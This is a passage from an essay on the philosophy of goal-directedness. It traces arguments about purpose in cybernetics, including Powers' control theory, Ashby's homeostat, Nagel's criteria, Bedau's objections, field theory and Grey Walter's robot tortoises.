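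This rule works well for words that describe what a thing does, but less well for words that describe why it does it. If a mechanical dog runs round a track behind a rabbit just as a real dog does, both are following it. But two people may cough in exactly the same way, one because she has bronchitis and the other because she wants to interrupt a speech, and only the first is ill. Rosenblueth and Wiener treated "purposeful" as a word like "following", while Taylor thought it was more like "ill".

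They had also criticised Taylor for never saying what he thought purpose was. In his rejoinder he accepted this, but denied that the omission weakened his own criticisms. He proposed that an agent behaves purposefully when it desires something and believes that the behaviour will help to bring it about. The belief need not be conscious. If a chair collapses under a man, we can say that he believed it would hold him, even if he had never thought about the chair.

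Taylor added that people don't have to watch their own behaviour to know their purposes. A woman rummaging in a drawer, for example, doesn't infer from the rummaging that she wants her keys. This is a difficulty for a definition of purpose that relies on observing behaviour.

He also pointed out that the cyberneticists' thesis was not new, since Perry had discussed virtually the same one in 1917. In 1914, Stevenson Smith had described many cases of the same sort of self-correction as "auto-adjustment" without ever connecting them with purpose. His account shows that someone can accept every fact about feedback and still see no purpose in it.

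Explaining behaviour by belief and desire deals easily with the missing goal. The alchemist can want the philosopher's stone and believe that his furnace will produce it even though there is no stone. But his desire is then directed at something that does not exist, which is just as puzzling as his behaviour was. Franz Brentano had made such directedness the distinguishing mark of mental phenomena. In a passage that Roderick Chisholm quotes in his chapter *Intentional Inexistence*, Brentano describes it as direction upon an object and adds that the object need not be real. A child can want a football that does not exist, for example, but cannot kick one. Taylor had moved the puzzle from the alchemist's behaviour into his mind, so anyone who hoped to explain minds mechanically would still face it.

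A short follow-up, *Purposeful and Non-Purposeful Behavior* (1951), suggested that the exchange had overlooked the psychological side of the problem. That seems harsh on Taylor, who had just defined purpose in terms of belief and desire.

### The cat at the empty mouse hole

In "Thoughts on Teleology" (1959), the Harvard philosopher Israel Scheffler used the example of a cat crouching at a mouse hole to separate two difficulties for the cybernetic definition. If the hole is empty, the cat is still waiting for a mouse, but no mouse is there to send it signals, and the cat will never reach a final condition in which it is correlated with one. The cat may smell a mouse that passed yesterday, but that smell came from one particular mouse, which another cat may have eaten since, and the waiting cat would be just as pleased with a different one. A defender of the definition therefore could not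 easily treat the smell as a signal from the goal.

Now suppose there is a mouse in the hole. The difficulty then is that there are too many candidates for the goal. If the cat catches the mouse, it will also have had some exercise, left a stain on the carpet and rid the house of a pest. The same crouching leads to all of these results, so why is the cat waiting for only one of them?

Scheffler also objected that the 1943 paper uses "goal" to mean both an object and a final condition. As Rózsahegyi reports his argument, only an object that exists throughout the behaviour can guide it with signals, so the goal has to be the object. But then there is no goal when the object is missing, and the cat at the empty hole is not waiting for anything.

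Rózsahegyi doubted that the object could be the whole goal even when it is present. Rosenblueth and Wiener had observed that one light-sensitive machine may seek a lamp while another avoids it. Both machines receive signals from the same lamp, so the difference between their goals lies in how each machine's construction connects light with movement. Rózsahegyi concluded that the goal must be a relation between machine and object, and that we cannot explain why it is this relation rather than the opposite one without mentioning the people who built the machine. But a hunting rifle also serves human purposes, so those purposes cannot explain how a target-seeking torpedo differs from it.

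Adding a condition to the definition solves only part of the problem. The cat would then count as waiting for a mouse because it would catch a mouse if one came out. This deals with the empty hole, but the cat would also catch a vole or a ball of wool, so the definition again gives it too many goals. The condition also helps little with the alchemist. We can hardly say what he would do with a real philosopher's stone, because there are no facts about how one would look or behave.

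### Putting the goal inside the system

If the goal can be absent from the cat's surroundings, perhaps it is inside the cat. William Powers, a physicist and electrical engineer who worked at a veterans' hospital in Chicago in the 1950s, developed this idea into a theory of behaviour now called perceptual control theory.

Powers (1978), in *Quantitative Analysis of Purposive Systems*, argued that psychologists had misread the diagram of a feedback loop in Wiener's *Cybernetics*. The arrow labelled "input", which enters the loop from the left, is the *reference signal*, the value with which the system compares what it senses. Psychologists naturally took it for a stimulus, such as a light or a sound. Engineers draw it as coming from outside because they build machines for people to adjust. In an organism, Powers argued, internal processes set the reference signal and nobody outside has access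 to it. He wrote that "another name for a natural reference signal is purpose".

He also thought that calling such loops a mere machine analogy got the history backwards. Before the engineers of the 1930s could automate a task such as keeping a liquid at a given acidity, they had to study how a human operator did it. They separated the operator's work into perceiving, comparing and acting, then built devices to do the same.

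Gary Cziko's chapter *A Psychological Perspective on Purpose* explains the theory with a car's cruise control. The driver presses a button at 65 miles an hour, and the system stores a signal representing that speed. If the car later reaches 70, the system subtracts the sensed speed from the stored one, gets −5, and reduces the fuel. The goal is therefore a signal already in the car.

A simplified calculation shows what the loop controls. Let *r* be the reference speed and *p* the sensed speed, and suppose the engine adds *G* times the error, or *G*(*r* − *p*), to the car's speed. A hill or wind adds an amount *d*, which is negative if it slows the car. Then *p* = *G*(*r* − *p*) + *d*, which rearranges to *p* = (*Gr* + *d*)/(1 + *G*). In the table, *G* is 99.

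| Situation | Reference speed | Effect of the road | Engine's contribution | Resulting speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level road | 65 | 0 | 64.35 | 64.35 |
| Uphill | 65 | −10 | 74.25 | 64.25 |
| Level road, new setting | 70 | 0 | 69.30 | 69.30 |

The hill would have slowed the car by 10 miles an hour, but the engine makes up 9.9 of that, so the car slows by only 0.1. Raising the reference speed by 5, however, raises the car's speed by almost 5. The engine's output varies to keep the sensed speed close to the reference. This is what Powers meant when he said that control systems control their input, not their output.

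It also gives us a way to rule out some of the surplus goals. A car on cruise control keeps its speed, but it also burns fuel and makes noise. Its fuel consumption rises on every hill, and nothing in the system opposes the rise, so steady fuel consumption is not its goal. Powers called such results irrelevant side effects. Staining the carpet is not the cat's goal either, since the cat would do nothing to make up for a missing stain. To find out whether the cat is after food or amusement, we could feed it and see whether it goes back to the hole.

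Powers showed how easily an observer can still get the goal wrong. In a common laboratory task, a person uses a control to keep a moving pointer aligned with a mark on a screen, and the experimenter calls the distance between them the "error". But the person could decide to hold the pointer slightly to one side of the mark. The experimenter would then measure a steady error where the person saw none, and could remove it only by stopping to persuade the person to aim at the mark. Taylor had worried that observers attribute their own purposes to what they observe. The experimenter does so here, although the person at the control also has a purpose.

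When a cat waits at an empty mouse hole, its reference signal might correspond to the feel of a mouse between its paws. The cat senses no mouse, so there is an error, and the error can last all afternoon even if there is no mouse. So far, the theory handles this case better than the 1943 definition does.

The reference signal explains less well where the cat waits. A torpedo's error shrinks as it turns toward its target, but a man looking for his keys has the same error in the kitchen as in the car until he finds them. The error alone gives him no reason to try one place before another, whereas a belief that he left the keys in the car does. The reference signal can replace desire in Taylor's account, but something else must replace belief.

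Treating perceptions as the goal also raises a problem. A cruise control senses how fast the wheels turn, so if someone fits wheels that are 2 per cent larger, a car that registers 65 will actually be doing 66.3, and the system will not correct it. It seems acceptable to say that a cruise control controls only the speed it senses. But if people also controlled only what they perceive, a man who hallucinated his keys would have got what he wanted. He wanted the actual keys, even though the hallucination might well stop him looking for them.

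### Who sets the reference

Cziko sees one fundamental difference between the cruise control and a human driver, which is that only the cruise control has a button for changing its goal. A passenger can ask the driver to slow down, but the driver may ignore the request or speed up to annoy the passenger. *A Psychological Perspective on Purpose* therefore places the origin of human goals somewhere inside the brain.

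The difference is real but less sharp than it looks. An engineer could add a sensor that lowers the reference speed when it rains, and the setting would then come from inside the machine. Powers himself arranged control systems in a hierarchy in which higher systems set the references of lower ones. For example, a driver who wants to arrive safely aims for a lower speed when the road ices over. A still higher system may have made safety a goal, but the series must end in a reference that no system in it has set.

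Von Glasersfeld looked for the origin of goals in past experience. In his example, someone jogs for the sake of his health. He runs because he believes, from experience, that jogging improves health, not because of his future health, which may never arrive. Von Glasersfeld called such a goal a "re-presentation", meaning a replayed experience rather than a picture of an object. A prisoner planning an escape compares his cell with his replay of life outside and chooses actions that have worked before.

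He contrasted this with the ultimate good that, in his reading of Aristotle, draws the whole world towards it. Nobody has experienced that end, so nobody can replay it or remember any steps that led to it. He thought scientists had been right to discard it, but wrong to discard goal-directed action along with it because both were called teleology.

Von Glasersfeld held that learning from consequences requires some notion of value, however elementary or unconscious, because memory alone does not supply a goal. A toddler who has burned a finger avoids the stove only because the child would rather not be hurt. A child who enjoyed burns could have the same memory and go straight back. This notion of value is close to the standing propensity that Perry had to assume, and it is hardly better explained.

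The philosopher's stone is a problem here too, since no alchemist had experienced one and so none could replay the experience. Von Glasersfeld allowed that the prisoner's vision of the outside may include things he only dreams of, and conceded that his model leaves out the creativity with which living things pursue goals that experience hasn't taught them how to reach. An alchemist could form the idea of the stone by combining things he had seen, such as lead, gold, and a little yeast transforming a lot of dough, but his past experience would then supply only the parts of the goal.

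### Is a stored goal an efficient cause?

In a cruise control, the stored speed signal is plainly a cause of the correction, since it exists beforehand and changing it moves the throttle. Von Glasersfeld quoted with approval the view that purposive activity involves only "a special organization of ordinary causal processes". Spinoza's complaint that final causes put the effect before its cause does not apply to a goal of this kind. The missing goal is also somewhat less mysterious, because a stored setting can affect the throttle now even if the state it specifies never comes about.

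A defender of final causes can still ask what the setting contributes *as a goal*. Suppose the reference signal is 6.5 volts. It affects the throttle in the same way whatever it stands for. We mention a goal only when we add that the voltage stands for 65 miles an hour. A final cause might then remain as the content of an efficient cause, provided that the setting really has content.

A cruise control setting of 6.5 volts stands for 65 miles an hour only because the speedometer produces that voltage at that speed. If a mechanic connected the engine's thermometer in place of the speedometer, the same voltage would stand for a temperature.

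Suppose the speedometer drifts until it produces 6.5 volts at 70. The loop still matches the two signals as closely as before, but the car now settles close to 70. This is a mistake only relative to the speed that the driver wanted or the maker promised. If we ignore both, we can just as well say that 6.5 volts now stands for 70. If a setting stands for whatever state the system settles at, it can never be wrong, which is a good reason to doubt that it represents anything.

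A cat has no driver or maker to supply the standard. Barandiaran and Rama, in *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness*, describe teleosemantics, a research programme that explains meaning by the biological norms that make error possible. Most of its supporters base those norms on *selected effects*, the effects for which past selection kept a trait. Barandiaran and Rama instead base them on *self-maintenance*, in which a living system's processes produce and renew the parts they depend on. They treat goals as temporary attractors, states towards which an animal's activity tends for a while, and connect these goals as means and ends to the upkeep of the whole system.

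Either approach could explain how a cat at an empty hole can be waiting for a mouse, and be mistaken. Mice fed the cat's ancestors, and a mouse would help keep this cat alive. An alchemist's search for the philosopher's stone is harder to explain, because the stone doesn't exist and so has never benefited anyone.

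## The homeostat and the ball in a bowl: goals defined by stability

The British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby thought that an account of goal-seeking should begin with facts about survival, such as the fact that a cat that never caught anything would starve. In *Design for a Brain*, Ashby (1952) called behaviour adaptive if it keeps an animal's *essential variables* within physiological limits. These are the quantities on which survival depends, such as body temperature or blood sugar.

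He rejected the more obvious idea that an animal behaves adaptively when it responds correctly to a stimulus. He complained that "correctly" could then mean only what the experimenter thinks the animal ought to do. His own definition partly answers Taylor's worry that observers bring in their own purposes when they choose a goal for something, because an observer can't decide how little sugar a rabbit can live on in the way he might decide what counts as a lorry's destination.

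Ashby put the limits for blood sugar at about 0.06 and 0.18 per cent. If the level falls below about 0.07 per cent, the adrenal glands release adrenaline, which makes the liver turn its stores into glucose, and the animal also grows hungry. If the level rises too far, the pancreas releases more insulin, and the liver, muscles and skin take glucose out of the blood. The physiologist Walter Cannon had named such self-regulation *homeostasis*, and Ashby extended the idea from the inside of the body to behaviour. He thought the same principle applied to a thirsty fish, which only has to swallow, and a thirsty antelope, which may have to travel a long way and find a path down to a river.

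Most of the body's internal responses are inborn. Ashby wanted to explain learned ones too, and his standard example was a kitten that meets an open fire. The kitten may paw at the fire as though it were a mouse, walk into it, or sit so far off that it stays cold. An experienced cat settles at a comfortable distance and moves closer or further away as the fire dies down or flares up. Something in the animal must have changed in between, and Ashby asked what could make it change in the right direction without anyone directing it.

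### A machine that changes its own connections

His answer was a machine, the homeostat of 1948, which Haug, in *The Thinking Machine* (2016), calls able to adapt itself to the environment. It has four units, each with a pivoted magnet on top. A wire on the magnet dips into a trough of water with a voltage across it, so the unit puts out a current roughly proportional to the magnet's distance from its central position. The current flows through coils in the other three units and pushes their magnets. Every magnet therefore affects the others and, through them, itself.

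Each connection has a strength, and a direction that determines whether a swing to the left in one unit pushes the next magnet left or right. Under some settings, the magnets come to rest at the centre and return there if pushed. Under others, a small movement comes back round the circuit as a push in the same direction, so the magnets swing out faster and faster.

Ashby put some of these settings under the control of stepping switches, one for each unit. Each switch has 25 positions, and he took their electrical values from a published table of random numbers. The four switches give 25⁴ = 390,625 combinations. When a magnet swings out to about 45 degrees, a relay closes and that unit's switch moves to its next position. The switch keeps moving at regular intervals until the magnet comes back.

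In one experiment, Ashby joined two units and reversed one of the connections by hand. In the table, a plus sign means the second magnet moves the same way as the first, and a minus sign means it moves the opposite way.

| Stage | Effect of unit 1 on unit 2 | Effect of unit 2 on unit 1 | A push on unit 1 comes back as |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | − | + | a push the other way |
| Ashby reverses one connection | + | + | a push the same way |
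| The switch reverses the other | + | − | a push the other way |

After the reversal, the magnets moved to their limits, and the switch happened to reach a suitable value on its first step. When Ashby reversed the connection again, the switch took three steps to reach one.

A switch leaves a setting that has failed and stays at the first one that works; no part of the machine picks out the better settings in advance. Ashby called such a system *ultrastable* and contrasted it with an aeroplane's automatic pilot. Suppose a mechanic connects the autopilot the wrong way round to the ailerons, the hinged surfaces that make a plane roll. It will respond to a small roll by increasing it, and will keep doing so however far the plane tilts. A homeostat in its place would also make the roll worse at first. But once the plane had tilted far enough, the homeostat's switches would start to move, and they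 would stop at a setting that levelled the plane if they reached one in time.

If one in ten of the homeostat's 390,625 settings were stable, a random search would find a stable one in about ten steps on average. But the search gets much longer as the system grows. If a hundred switches each had an even chance of being right, and all had to be right at once, the search would take about 2<sup>100</sup> trials, or more than 10<sup>30</sup>. A kitten therefore can't learn about fires by randomly resetting its whole brain. If the switches could keep their own successes, each would need only two tries on average.

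Ashby called the homeostat's behaviour adaptation because he believed simple animals do the same thing. He quoted the zoologist Herbert Jennings on *Stentor*, a single-celled animal that lives in a tube. Jennings let grains of red dye drift onto it. At first it did nothing. Then it bent to one side, briefly reversed the current of water that carried the grains, and contracted into its tube. When the grains kept coming, it broke loose and swam away. Ashby defined this kind of trial and error as a series of attempts, each different from the last but no better, that ends when the irritation stops.

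Perry denied that the thermostat has a purpose because its response doesn't depend on what the response achieves. But a setting in the homeostat persists because of what it achieved, so the homeostat seems to meet the condition Perry added.

The homeostat also coped with a change that Ashby had not thought of when he built it. He joined two of the magnets with a light glass fibre, so they had to move together. The system became unstable, and the switches moved until their settings made it stable again. When he removed the fibre, the system became unstable once more, so the new settings depended on the fibre. Pickering (2008), in *Brains, Selves and Spirituality in the History of Cybernetics*, similarly describes adaptation in general as adaptation to specific others as they appear and never to the world once and for all.

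Calling the homeostat's behaviour "adaptation" overstates its likeness to an animal's in one respect. Ashby called the positions of the magnets the machine's *main* variables, and used "essential" for the quantities that an organism must keep within limits to survive. An animal dies if its temperature goes far enough outside those limits, but a homeostat is undamaged if its magnets stay at their furthest points. The 45-degree limit matters only because of how Ashby arranged the relay. He was also unsure how far survival could serve as the measure of adaptation in people. He said it was not easy to decide whether the Roman soldier who killed Archimedes was better adapted than Archimedes, and that he was dealing mainly with simpler creatures.

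### From stability to a definition

Several philosophers tried to define having a goal in terms of stability. In *A Cybernetic Analysis of Goal-Directedness*, Simon (1976) groups Gerd Sommerhoff, R. B. Braithwaite and Ernest Nagel, who all wanted to replace words such as "purpose" with words that do not refer to purposes.

Sommerhoff proposed the concept of *directive correlation* in *Analytical Biology* (1950). An animal's response is directively correlated with its circumstances if some earlier event affects both, if the two match in the way the goal requires, and if they would still have matched had the earlier event been somewhat different. For example, a cold night makes a sleeping dog lose more heat and, through nerves in its skin, makes its body produce more. If the dog loses 60 watts and produces 60, its temperature stays the same. On a colder night it might lose 80 and produce 80,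 but if it still produced only 60, it would cool down. The dog's heat production is directed at a steady temperature because it would match heat loss across a range of conditions, so we cannot establish the goal from one night's measurements.

Ashby and the engineer Roger Conant later explained the scheme with an airport. They distinguish a subset of "good" events from everything that might happen there, and treat the control tower as a regulator that keeps events within that subset. The rest of the system includes the aircraft's positions and remaining fuel. "Good" here is only a label for the outcomes that effective regulation ensures. A saboteur in the tower who made planes collide despite fog and the pilots' evasions would also have achieved directive correlation, with collisions as the goal.

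Braithwaite, a Cambridge philosopher, emphasised *plasticity* in his *Scientific Explanation* (1953). Andrew's *Criteria for Systems Models and Their Application to a Sociological Theory* (1961) summarises a plastic system as one that can reach the same goal by different routes and in a variety of circumstances. Observers can learn those circumstances by watching similar systems. This gives teleological explanation a practical use that doesn't compete with mechanism. For example, someone who lets the cat out in the morning can predict that it will be home for supper without knowing which gardens it will cross or which gates will be shut.

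Nagel worked out the most influential version in *The Structure of Science* (1961) and returned to it in lectures published as *Goal-Directed Processes in Biology* (1977) and a companion article. He treated being goal-directed as a property of how a whole system is organised, while a rival view made it depend on an internal program, such as a genetic code. In his *Review of Ernest Nagel, Teleology Revisited*, Patrick Suppes agreed with Nagel that people call behaviour goal-directed without being able to examine any such program.

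Nagel required a goal-directed system to have two features, *plasticity* and *persistence*. A system is plastic if it can reach its goal state by different paths or from different starting points. It is persistent if, within limits, it adjusts its behaviour when something would otherwise keep it from that state.

His main example was the water in a mammal's blood, which stays at about 90 per cent. In his simplified account, the kidneys remove water from the blood and the muscles release water into it, and many combinations of the two can maintain the same goal state. If an animal has 5,000 grams of blood, of which 4,500 are water, and loses 100 grams of water by sweating, the concentration falls to about 89.8 per cent. The muscles might then release 60 grams more than usual while the kidneys remove 40 grams less. If the muscles could release only 30 grams more, the blood would stay short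 of water for longer, and the kidneys would go on removing less until they had saved the other 70.

### The ball in the bowl

The psychologist William McDougall, whom Ashby quotes, contrasted a billiard ball with a guinea pig. The ball stays where it comes to rest, but a guinea pig put on the grass runs back to its hole and tries to get round any obstacle. McDougall took this persistence to be characteristic of life. Ashby remarked that McDougall could hardly have found a clearer example of stability. But the contrast depends on the ball being on a flat table, because a ball in a bowl also goes back to its place, whichever way someone pushes it.

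The ball seems to meet both of Nagel's requirements. It reaches the bottom from any point on the side, and it returns there after a push. We can even predict where it will end up without calculating its path, which is the kind of prediction Braithwaite valued.

According to Suppes's *Reflections on Ernest Nagel's 1977 Dewey Lectures*, Nagel pointed out that one can state classical mechanics itself in teleological language, by using principles on which some quantity takes an extreme value. We could say, for instance, that the ball seeks the point of lowest energy. This helped him argue that biology has no special claim on teleological explanation, but it makes it harder to exclude the ball from the class of goal-directed systems, as he wanted to do. He conceded that if nearly every process that restores an equilibrium has a goal, calling something goal-directed no longer distinguishes it from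 anything.

He therefore added a condition, adapted from Sommerhoff, that the variables governing the process must be *independent*. At any moment, the value of one must be compatible, within limits, with any value of the others.

The ball fails this test because its distance from the centre of the bowl fixes the force on it. Near the bottom of a round bowl of radius *r*, a ball of mass *m* at a small distance *x* from the centre is subject to a force of about *mgx*/*r* towards the centre, where *g* is the strength of gravity. A ball two centimetres out therefore cannot be subject to the same force as a ball one centimetre out. The regulation of water in the blood passes the test, because no law of nature ties the rate at which the kidneys work to the amount of water in the blood. A diuretic drug, for example, can make the kidneys remove water from an animal that is already short of it.

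In a healthy animal, however, the kidneys do slow down when the blood is short of water, and the example depends on their doing so. If we apply the condition to a working system, it excludes the blood as well as the ball. The philosopher Andrew Woodfield pressed this objection, and Nagel replied that we should disregard any dependence that the system itself brings about. The spread of the arms on Watt's governor and the speed of the steam engine are related only through the linkage, so if someone disconnects the governor, any spread is compatible with any speed.

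The philosopher Mark Bedau answered in *Goal-directed systems and the good* that we can dismantle a bowl too. If we slice off its sides, moving a marble away from the centre no longer produces a force that brings it back. The force's dependence on the marble's position was therefore due partly to the bowl's structure, just as the governor's dependence was due to the linkage.

A defender of Nagel can reply that the governor, unlike the bowl, can be moved separately from what it corrects. When the governor is unhitched, we can still lift its arms by hand while the engine runs at any speed we like. Slicing up the bowl ends the correction but leaves no separate correcting part to move. We might therefore require a goal-directed system to have a correcting part that we could adjust separately from whatever it corrects. Kidneys meet this requirement, but the side of a bowl seems not to.

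But the outlet of a mountain lake does too. Heavy rain raises the water level, more water runs out, and the lake returns to its old level. A boulder could block the outlet whatever the rainfall, so only the shape of the land makes the outflow depend on the rain. Most people would still deny that the lake has a goal, though the philosopher Matthew Tugby allows in his book *Teleology* that the water cycle might well be a goal-directed system.

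Bedau also argued that making a pendulum more complex does not give it a goal. He imagined a pendulum on a rubber band whose length varies with temperature, which gives it two independent variables. He then put a magnet under a steel bob, so that two independent forces restore it to rest. His most elaborate pendulum hangs from a balloon over an electromagnet powered by a distant waterfall, and the temperature of its rubber band depends on the number of vehicles on the Golden Gate Bridge.

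The homeostat suggests another condition, that a system with a goal must be able to change its own connections when they fail to bring it back to a stable state. A ball cannot reshape its bowl in this way. The condition excludes the lake and all of Bedau's pendulums, but it also excludes the governor, and probably the regulation of water in the blood, because they work with fixed connections.

Ashby noticed that the contrast depends on what we count as the system's variables. If we include the positions of the switches, the homeostat is a single system with one permanent pattern of behaviour, and its settling is ordinary stability. We could picture it as a ball that rolls about in a large, uneven bowl until it drops into one of many hollows.

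### Does a goal have to be good for something?

Bedau concluded that these definitions fail because they leave out value. A woodpecker's search for grubs benefits the woodpecker, and a governor benefits the people who use the engine. But a marble's return to the bottom of a bowl need not benefit anything.

To test the idea, he imagined an animal whose sense of balance comes from a marble-like body inside a bowl-like organ. The marble rolls exactly as before, but its movement now has a function and belongs to a goal-directed system. He denied that the more complex surroundings make the difference, because a solar system full of rings, moons and comets could also contain a simple equilibrium system without either having a goal.

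On Bedau's account, water is good for a plant because the plant has interests of its own, such as survival, and water promotes them. A steady flow of water also sustains the vortex in an emptying bath, but the vortex has no interests, so the water is not good for it. A goal is not good merely because somebody cares about it. Caring whether the marble reaches the bottom doesn't give the marble a goal, and undiscovered species have goals that nobody cares about. Bedau offered value as a necessary but not sufficient condition. He also allowed that a system's behaviour may have a goal without doing any good, if an appropriate person believed or intended that it would.

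The imaginary organ is a weaker test than it looks, because it adds both a control system and a beneficiary. The solar system has neither, so it doesn't separate them. A better test would keep the control and remove the benefit. For example, lightning might fuse some scrap metal into a working thermostat and heater that keep an empty cave at 20 degrees. No one intended this or benefits from it. Perry would presumably have said that the device's design history makes no difference to how it regulates the cave, while Warren would have denied that it had a purpose. People who share Bedau's view will agree with Warren, but the example gives them no new reason to.

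Goals can also harm those who pursue them. An alcoholic searching the house for a hidden bottle shows persistence and plasticity, and he may believe that finding it would be bad for him. Bedau could say that the search uses abilities that generally benefit the man. That is plausible, but it assigns value only to the abilities, not to this particular goal.

A follower of Nagel can also ask what makes a plant different from a vortex. Bedau acknowledged that explaining this would take a theory of value. He thought we might have to explain goals and goods together, and that this would not make either explanation empty. But if a plant has interests because of how it is organised, for instance because it makes and repairs its own parts, then the value that Bedau found missing would depend on a fact about systems, though not one that Nagel proposed.

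### A guiding field

The biologist Daniel McShea accepted the ball in the bowl as a goal-directed system. In *Upper-directed systems* (2012), he argued that food-seeking animals, thermostats, torpedoes and developing embryos share one organisation, in which an entity moves within a larger structure that contains it. He and his colleague Gunnar Babcock have since developed this view under the name field theory.

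Babcock and McShea's favourite example is a sea turtle returning to the beach where it hatched. *Goal Directedness and the Field Concept* (2023) explains that the turtle steers by the earth's magnetic field. The turtle can start from many places, and currents can carry it off course, but the field is there wherever it goes, so it can always correct its direction. The size of the field therefore accounts for both plasticity and persistence, without requiring a future event to cause present behaviour.

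They use "field" broadly, for any extended physical structure that contains an entity and acts on it in a consistent way. *Field goals* (2022), a conference abstract, adds the examples of the sun's rays around a sunflower and the satellite signals that guide a self-driving car. A field can also lie inside an organism, as long as it is outside the part it guides. A chemical gradient in an embryo, for example, is outside the cells that move along it.

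Babcock and McShea deliberately chose one hard case, caribou driven by mosquitoes. The case is hard because a mosquito is much smaller than a caribou and hardly seems to be a field. By the estimates Babcock and McShea cite, the mosquitoes of the Alaskan Arctic together weigh about 96 million pounds at their summer peak and can take up to 300 millilitres of blood a day from a single caribou. The herd moves towards places with fewer mosquitoes, and at this scale the insects act like a chemical gradient.

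Babcock and McShea's best experimental example is a dung beetle. After making a ball of dung, the beetle has to get away from the pile in a straight line before other beetles steal the ball. When researchers fitted beetles with small shields that blocked their view of the night sky, the beetles became disoriented, while those that could see the Milky Way kept to straight paths. Babcock and McShea infer that an account of the beetle's nerves and muscles alone leaves out what guides it, though their chapter *Agency as Internal Control* (2024) describes parts such as the visual system and motor controls as undeniably necessary.

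The experiment is good evidence that the beetles use the sky, but much weaker evidence that only the field directs them, because the Milky Way carries no information about where the dung pile is. Beetles can leave the pile in different directions under the same stars. The sky helps each beetle keep to its initial direction, but the beetle's own mechanism has to set that direction as the one to keep.

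The turtles raise a similar difficulty. Two turtles from different beaches can swim in opposite directions from the same spot, so the magnetic field at that spot cannot explain why their goals differ. Babcock and McShea could reply that each turtle also got its destination from the field, by learning the magnetic field of its own beach as a hatchling. If so, the turtle now carries a record of the destination inside it, where Powers put the reference signal.

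The homeostat also has no obvious guiding field. No gradient leads the switches towards a good setting, and they stop only when the magnets come back. If we called the surrounding circuit a field because it keeps the switches moving until then, almost any surroundings that affect a thing would count as a field.

Babcock and McShea acknowledge the charge that their theory is too broad, citing the philosopher Justin Garson, and reply that the concept of a mechanism is just as permissive. *Elusive but everywhere*, their essay for general readers, applies the theory to everything from falling rocks to turtles. They treat goal-directedness as a matter of degree and regard the ball in the bowl as only minimally goal-directed. In a paper in the journal *Ratio*, they use the theory to question the usual dichotomies about teleology. They argue that each dichotomy has an alternative, including the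 one between systems that can intend or prefer things and systems that cannot.

Treating goal-directedness as a matter of degree would answer Nagel's worry that the concept no longer distinguishes anything, as long as the degrees can be measured. *Operationalizing Goal Directedness* (Lee and McShea 2020) works with two features, persistence and plasticity. But a ball in a bowl does very well on both, since it returns to the bottom from every point in the bowl, whereas a woodpecker often fails to find a grub. Babcock and McShea rank the ball low because it is very simple, which makes complexity a third criterion. Bedau's pendulum, with its rubber band and bridge traffic, is not simple, so it can't be ranked low for the same reason.

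Babcock and McShea hold that every agent is goal-directed but that some goal-directed things are not agents, because an agent also needs an internal organisation that gives it some degree of control. Although the homeostat depends on people for power, it can change its own connections, so by this standard it seems closer to being an agent than the ball does.

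## The robot tortoise and the swimming bacterium: need, metabolism and self-maintenance

Ashby's homeostat stayed on its bench, but in the same years another British cyberneticist, William Grey Walter, built machines that moved about the floor and carried their own batteries. Walter was a physiologist at the Burden Neurological Institute in Bristol, where he studied the brain's electrical rhythms. He built the first two machines, Elmer and Elsie, at home with his wife Vivian. He gave them the mock-zoological name *Machina speculatrix*, but they became famous as the tortoises.

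Holland's *The first biologically inspired robots* dates Grey Walter's robot tortoises to 1949, but cites a newspaper report from that December that one of them, Elmer, was already more than a year old. *M. speculatrix* transcribes a press report dated February 1948 about a Walter tortoise that supposedly recognised voices and disliked men. Robots that followed a light were not new. Boden's *Grey Walter’s Anticipatory Tortoises* mentions a French mechanical dog of 1929 that followed an electric torch and barked when the torch came too near its nose. But Walter meant his machines as models of a nervous system.

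Walter wanted to know whether complex behaviour requires many nerve cells or only rich connections among a few. He imagined a brain of two cells, A and B, and counted seven ways it could work. Neither cell is active, only A is, only B is, or both are active independently; or A drives B, B drives A, or each drives the other. According to Walter, an observer could identify the first four by watching, but would have to interfere with the system to identify the other three. If he was right, watching what a thing does can miss important differences even in a brain of two cells.

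### Two receptors, two valves, two motors

*The Design of M. Speculatrix* (Walter, 1953) lists the tortoise's parts as two receptors, two nerve cells and two effectors. The nerve cells were valves, the glass tubes that amplified signals before transistors. The effectors were two motors, one that drove the single front wheel and one that steered it by turning it round and round in one direction. One receptor was a photocell on the steering column, so it always faced the way the front wheel pointed. The other was a switch that closed when something pushed the shell or a slope tilted it.

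| Condition | Driving motor | Steering motor | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dark | Half speed | Full speed | The tortoise loops across the floor |
| Moderate light | Full speed | Off | It heads roughly towards the light |
| Bright light | Full speed | Half speed | It veers away |
| Shell pushed or tilted | Alternates between half and full | Alternates between full and half | It turns and pushes by turns |

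When the photocell picks up a moderate light, the steering motor stops and leaves the front wheel at whatever angle it has reached, usually a little off target. The tortoise therefore drifts until it loses the light. The motor then starts again, the photocell comes round, and the tortoise sets off on a slightly better heading. In notes that Holland prints in full, Walter describes this as negative feedback because it gradually reduces the aiming error.

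The tortoise responds to obstacles through positive feedback. When an obstacle closes the shell switch, the switch connects the output of the second valve to the input of the first, and the two valves oscillate about once a second. They no longer respond to light, and the tortoise butts and turns until it is free. Walter pointed out that this helps the tortoise reach a lamp behind an obstacle. So a system can need more than negative feedback to reach its goal, even if negative feedback does most of the steering.

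Walter also remarked that a tortoise with two photocells would make a better missile but a worse animal. It would keep more closely to a beam of light, but someone would first have to aim it roughly in the right direction. With one rotating photocell, the tortoise explores even in the dark, when it has no signal from any target. Pickering stresses that the tortoises found their way about without representing their surroundings. It is harder to say that a tortoise in an unlit room is *looking for* a lamp, because nothing in its circuit specifies a lamp as the thing to find.

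Walter went further and described the tortoise's ability to choose between two equal lamps as free will "in the sense of unpredictability", though he acknowledged that the mechanism was deterministic. A donkey exactly halfway between two equal bales of hay is supposed to starve because it has no reason to prefer either. The tortoise does not get stuck, because its photocell detects one lamp before the other. This supports the more modest conclusion that a simple mechanism can choose between equal options.

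Walter also claimed that the tortoises flickered and jigged in front of mirrors. Each tortoise had a small headlamp that went out whenever the steering stopped. The headlamp's reflection stopped the steering, which put out the headlamp, which started the steering again. Nautilus' *The Tortoises That Inspired Modern Robotics* quotes Walter's remark that in an animal this might count as evidence of "some degree of self-awareness". The evidence that they did this at all is poor. Holland points out that in the surviving photograph, Elsie carries a candle much brighter than the headlamp and seems only to approach the mirror, bump into it and back off.

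### A tortoise low on charge

Walter built the tortoises a hutch containing a 20-watt lamp and a battery charger. A tortoise with a fresh battery veered away from the lamp when it got close. As the battery ran down, the valves amplified less, so the tortoise no longer responded to the lamp as a bright light and ran straight in. The charger then disabled its motors until the battery was full, after which the lamp repelled it again.

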